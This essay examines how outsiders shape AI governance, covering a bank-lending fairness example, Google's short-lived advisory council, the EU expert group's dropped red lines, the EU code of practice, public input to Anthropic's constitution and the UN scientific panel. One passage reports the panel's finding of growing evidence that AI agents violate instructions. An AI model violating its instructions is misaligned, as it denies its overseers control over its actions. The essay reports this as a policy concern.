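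### Two definitions of a fair loan

Suppose a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan. It has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the software gives each a high or low score. In both groups, 90% of high scorers would repay a loan and 40% of low scorers would. Group A has 80 high scorers and group B has 40. So 80 people in group A would repay (72 high scorers and 8 low scorers), and 60 in group B would (36 high scorers and 24 low scorers).

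The bank could call its lending fair if the people it approves are equally likely to repay in both groups, or if people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in both groups. Lending only to high scorers passes the first test but fails the second badly, because it approves 72 of the 80 people in group A who would repay but only 36 of the 60 in group B.

The bank could fix that by also lending to 45 of group B's 60 low scorers, picked at random. Or it could turn away a third of group A's high scorers. The table shows the average results.

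| Rule | Good borrowers who get a loan (A, B) | Approved borrowers who repay (A, B) | Unpaid loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to high scorers only | 90%, 60% | 90%, 90% | 12 |
| Also lend to 45 low scorers in B | 90%, 90% | 90%, 64% | 39 |
| Lend to high scorers, but refuse a third of those in A | 60%, 60% | 90%, 90% | 9 |

A social scientist can check whether the numbers in an engineer's calculations are accurate. A bank rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the figure of 40% for low scorers may be a guess. A researcher could test it by having the bank lend to a random sample of these applicants and recording how many repay. She could also follow the borrowers who default to learn how it affects them, since one may owe a late fee and another may lose her car. She could also ask whether people in group B have stopped applying because they expect to be refused.

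An ethicist can examine what the bank is trying to achieve. The last rule in the table passes both tests and leaves the fewest unpaid loans, but it takes loans away from 24 people who would have repaid and does nothing for group B. If that seems perverse, the bank's aim is presumably to get loans to good borrowers in group B rather than to equalize two percentages.

Lending to the 45 low scorers as well as the high scorers gives loans to 18 more people who would repay and 27 more who would not. This is worth doing only if refusing a good borrower is at least 1.5 times as bad as making a loan that someone can't repay. An ethicist can stop the bank from hiding its choice of ratio behind an accuracy figure, though she can't prove what the ratio should be. She might also ask whether it is fair to refuse a low scorer in group A when someone in group B with the same score gets a loan, which discrimination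 law may not allow.

People in group B may know something that neither expert does. They might point out that the software ignores rent, which many of them have paid on time for years. If rent records helped the bank recognise some of the 24 good borrowers with low scores, it could approve them without taking on as many unpaid loans. People in group B also have a claim to be heard even if they tell the bank nothing new, because they will live with the decision.

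### Who chooses the outsiders

In practice, outsiders have taken part in several ways, and the details differ a lot.

| Arrangement | Who chose the members | What they worked from | Whom they could bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council (2019) | Google | Questions from Google | Nobody |
| EU expert group (2018–2020) | The European Commission | Their own drafts and public comments | Nobody |
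| EU code of practice (2024–2025) | Participants applied, and the EU's AI Office chose the chairs | Successive drafts | Companies that sign |
| Anthropic's public constitution (2023) | Anthropic and a nonprofit partner recruited a sample of Americans | Other participants' statements | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel (2026) | The Secretary-General proposed them and the General Assembly appointed them | Mostly published research | Nobody |

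Google's council might have seen confidential product plans, but it was also the easiest to dissolve. Google announced it on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) said that its eight members would consider the hardest questions under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. The members included a behavioural economist, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, an expert in psychology and AI, and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

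Within a week, one member had declined the invitation and Google staff had petitioned against another, according to Time. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The protesters therefore changed Google's mind, but only about whether to have a council.

Anthropic has a more durable arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company designed it so that its members, who hold no Anthropic shares, would eventually choose a majority of the board. The trust has appointed several directors, and it can request an outside review of the company's risk report. But it already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the trustees agreed with the change, tried to soften it or had little influence.

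### The red lines that came back

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and advise on policy. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 52 experts, 26 of them from companies or their lobby groups and only four of them experts in ethics. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counted 26 business representatives, but out of 56 members, perhaps because it included people who joined later. Internal documents show that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer from business.

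Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online shop Zalando, were assigned to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out completely. They drew up several after holding workshops. Metzinger says that industry representatives then threatened to leave the group unless the word "non-negotiable" was removed from the document. The group's chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove it. Metzinger (2019) objected in a presentation at the European Parliament that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, so a document that offers only trade-offs can't address such cases.

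This is mostly Metzinger's account, though Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC also described pressure from industry. The head of the lobby group DigitalEurope, whom Pachl named, would not comment on the red lines, but in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she praised the expert group as very diverse.

The guidelines, published in April 2019, were not binding and contained no red lines. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best document in the world on the subject.

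Two months later, the same group published its policy recommendations, which included a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* from ALLAI, which three of the group's members founded. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 included much of what Metzinger had wanted, in some form.

| Red line that Metzinger and Bergmann proposed | What the Commission proposed in 2021 |
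|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A ban on social scoring by public authorities |
| Automatically identifying people by their faces | A ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that operates in disguise | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing, since the Act does not cover military AI |

The group also influenced the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission wrote that it had derived these from the group's guidelines, which list "human agency and oversight" as the first of seven requirements, so the Act's rule on human oversight comes partly from an expert group. Experts can evidently get an idea into law, but the idea may still fail in practice, because this rule relies on reviewers who often miss errors.

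EUobserver notes that the Commission used only five of the seven requirements and called environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act". All seven appear in Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, but as non-binding principles.

This is the clearest case here of outsiders changing a binding rule, because the lawmaker named them as a source. But the Commission has a reason to make its consultations look useful, and it was hearing from many other people. It received 1,215 responses to its 2020 White Paper on AI, which set out its early plans for the law. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the expert group complained that the White Paper had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. Someone else might well have proposed a ban on social scoring, since China's example had already made it notorious.

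The ethicists in the expert group also disagreed among themselves. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including AI that becomes intelligent enough to act independently. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and another ethicist, Virginia Dignum, threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in, and that the group cut the discussion to a footnote. Even Metzinger thought such scenarios very unlikely. Seven years later, the UN's scientific panel noted in the summary of its first report that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI were lacking. More ethicists would not necessarily have helped the group anticipate this problem.

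### A thousand people and one code

The EU tried to involve a much wider range of people in its code of practice on general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024, including companies, academics, campaigners and copyright holders. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. Participants could comment in meetings, or in writing within two weeks.

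The 13 experts (Euronews, 2025) had limited time. If each of 1,000 participants had sent five pages of comments on a draft, each expert would have had about 385 pages to read, assuming they divided the comments without overlap. Participants who have another way to get the experts' attention have an advantage in such a process.

The AI Office invited AI developers to separate workshops with the chairs of the EU AI Code of Practice, on the grounds that the code was mainly for them. Research by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that 15 American companies took part in these workshops, Euronews reports. Other participants had their own workshops, where they could do little more than upvote questions with emojis, though they could also send written comments. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that a few leading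 American companies had bilateral meetings and were the only ones to see the latest version of the text.

It is reasonable to ask developers whether a proposed test is technically possible, because they may be the only ones who know. It is harder to justify showing the latest draft only to them, because campaigners can't object to changes they haven't seen.

The other participants do seem to have changed the text, though mostly by their own account:

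- WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from a human rights group, describes some of the updates as an answer to civil society's calls for stronger standards.
- The European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the final code's references to "democratic processes" and "harmful manipulation", but found them too vague and said the process had marginalised civil society.
- Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the final code reflects most of the organisation's recommendations. However, technology companies founded the Partnership, so this is weaker evidence of influence from outside the industry.

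Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that he and others had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. But according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, he also joined other members in alleging that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that cut provisions on public transparency and weakened those on risk assessment. Both claims can be true, since participants may have won some wording in the open drafts and lost other wording at the end, when fewer people could see the text.

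*The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) reports that the number of participants had grown to more than 1,400 by the time the code's final version came out in July 2025. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so its wording has practical consequences.

Outsiders have less influence over the AI Act's technical standards for high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that academics and civil society groups can join the European committee that writes the standards, but few do, because they lack the money or don't know they can. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, while a small charity might have to drop a campaign to do the same.

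### Asking the public

Experts and campaigners are a small and unusual part of the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its AI models. Participants cast about 38,000 votes on short statements about how an AI system should behave and contributed more than 1,100 statements of their own.

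The organisers turned the statements with broad support into principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from this exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The result is modest, but it can be traced from members of the public to a product that people used.

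Other small groups may not get the support that disability rights did. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population has only about ten members, so it depends on others to support its statements. The method also favours views that most participants share. If half the participants wanted the bank to lend to more low scorers in group B and half did not, neither view would enter the constitution, and the company would have to settle the question itself. The organisers also decided which statements to remove or combine and how much agreement was enough.

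OpenAI has run similar experiments. In 2023, it gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers, then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It changed some passages as a result and declined other changes that participants favoured.

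Both companies asked the public how a model should behave but kept the final decision for themselves. Neither asked whether to build a more powerful model, or how much testing it should have before release. Pichai's comment that this is "not for a company to decide" seems to apply to those questions too.

### The UN's scientific panel

The newest arrangement is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, according to the United Nations. No country has more than two members, and all members must disclose potential conflicts of interest. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist, and the other, Maria Ressa, is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members also include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, and Sonia Livingstone, a social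 psychologist who studies children's lives online.

The selection of the UN's AI panel still became political. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that 117 countries voted for the members in February 2026, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it had doubts about the expert Russia nominated, who it said helped run a state-owned bank.

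The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, presents the panel's first findings. The panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and growing evidence of such violations. It also found that dozens of tools for building ethics and human rights into AI are in use, but that these rarely measure whether they work in the real world. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which, by the time governments have good evidence about an AI system, it may be too late to act on it.

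The panel doesn't set rules or recommend policies, and five months is too short to expect its report to lead to a law. For now, its main achievement is giving every government the same assessment, which matters because most countries lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models themselves. A small country's regulator can now check a company's claims against the panel's assessment instead of relying only on the company's own documents.

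### Ethics washing

Metzinger calls it "ethics washing" when companies take part in an ethics debate to delay or prevent regulation. There is some evidence of such delay in the EU expert group, which interrupted its discussion of new laws in November 2018 because members feared that the ethics guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta point out that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws.

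But the same guidelines became the basis for requirements in a proposed law two years later. Some members may have worked on them to delay regulation, and others to prepare for it. Looking at what happens to the outsiders' advice is probably more useful than guessing at motives. If a company must reply to the advice publicly by a fixed date, and the members are free to criticise the reply, it is harder for the company to include them just for show. The public knows about the red lines largely because Metzinger complained.

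He also suggested moving the debate from companies' committees and events to universities, where it could be independent. That may not be enough, because at least nine of the expert group's academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with financial ties to big technology companies, according to EUobserver. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft. Floridi said his funders did not influence his work, and nothing in the article shows that they did.

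Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto thinks the problem is mainly selection. Academics who are critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for their money, so the companies fund people who already agree with them. The group can then lean towards industry even if every academic in it is sincere. Disclosure would help outsiders judge this, but the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data.

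A better balance of members would not have saved the red lines by itself, though. If a group needs everyone's agreement, a few members who threaten to walk out can block a proposal however many others support it. Industry blocked the red lines this way, and two ethicists blocked the section on long-term risks. Letting members publish a dissenting opinion would weaken that threat, because the group could keep a proposal that some members opposed, and those members could explain why.

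### Speed and authority

Another objection is that consulting so many people takes too long. The expert group spent nine months on its guidelines, and the code of practice took a little over nine. The UN panel published its first report four months after its first meeting. These are long periods in AI, but short compared with the wait for the AI Act's human oversight rules to apply. Cutting consultation would therefore save less time than it seems, and a government could introduce temporary rules while it consults.

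Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups praised how inclusive the drafting was but found that its speed and the technical knowledge it required made it hard to take part. A company with 20 policy staff can respond to a long draft within two weeks more easily than a charity with two staff. Companies may therefore have the most influence over a fast process, even if it is open.

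The most serious objection is that nobody elected the experts. Reasoning about fairness better than most people doesn't give a philosopher the right to decide how much unfairness others must accept. Thiébault Weber, who represented European trade unions in the European Commission's expert group, said it was "not a democratic process at all", because the Commission chose the members and never explained its criteria. A random sample of the public is more representative than a panel of experts, but voters can't remove it either if they dislike its decisions.

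This is a strong argument against letting experts make the rules, but not against asking for their advice. Metzinger himself wanted rules that were binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate, and the red lines gained that authority only when elected politicians adopted some of them as law. The same division of labour would work for the bank. A social scientist can estimate that lending to more people in group B means 27 more unpaid loans for every 18 more that are repaid. An ethicist can explain what is at stake in accepting or refusing that exchange, and people in group B can say how a refusal harms them. A legislature should then decide which definition of fairness the bank has to meet, because voters can hold it responsible if it chooses badly.
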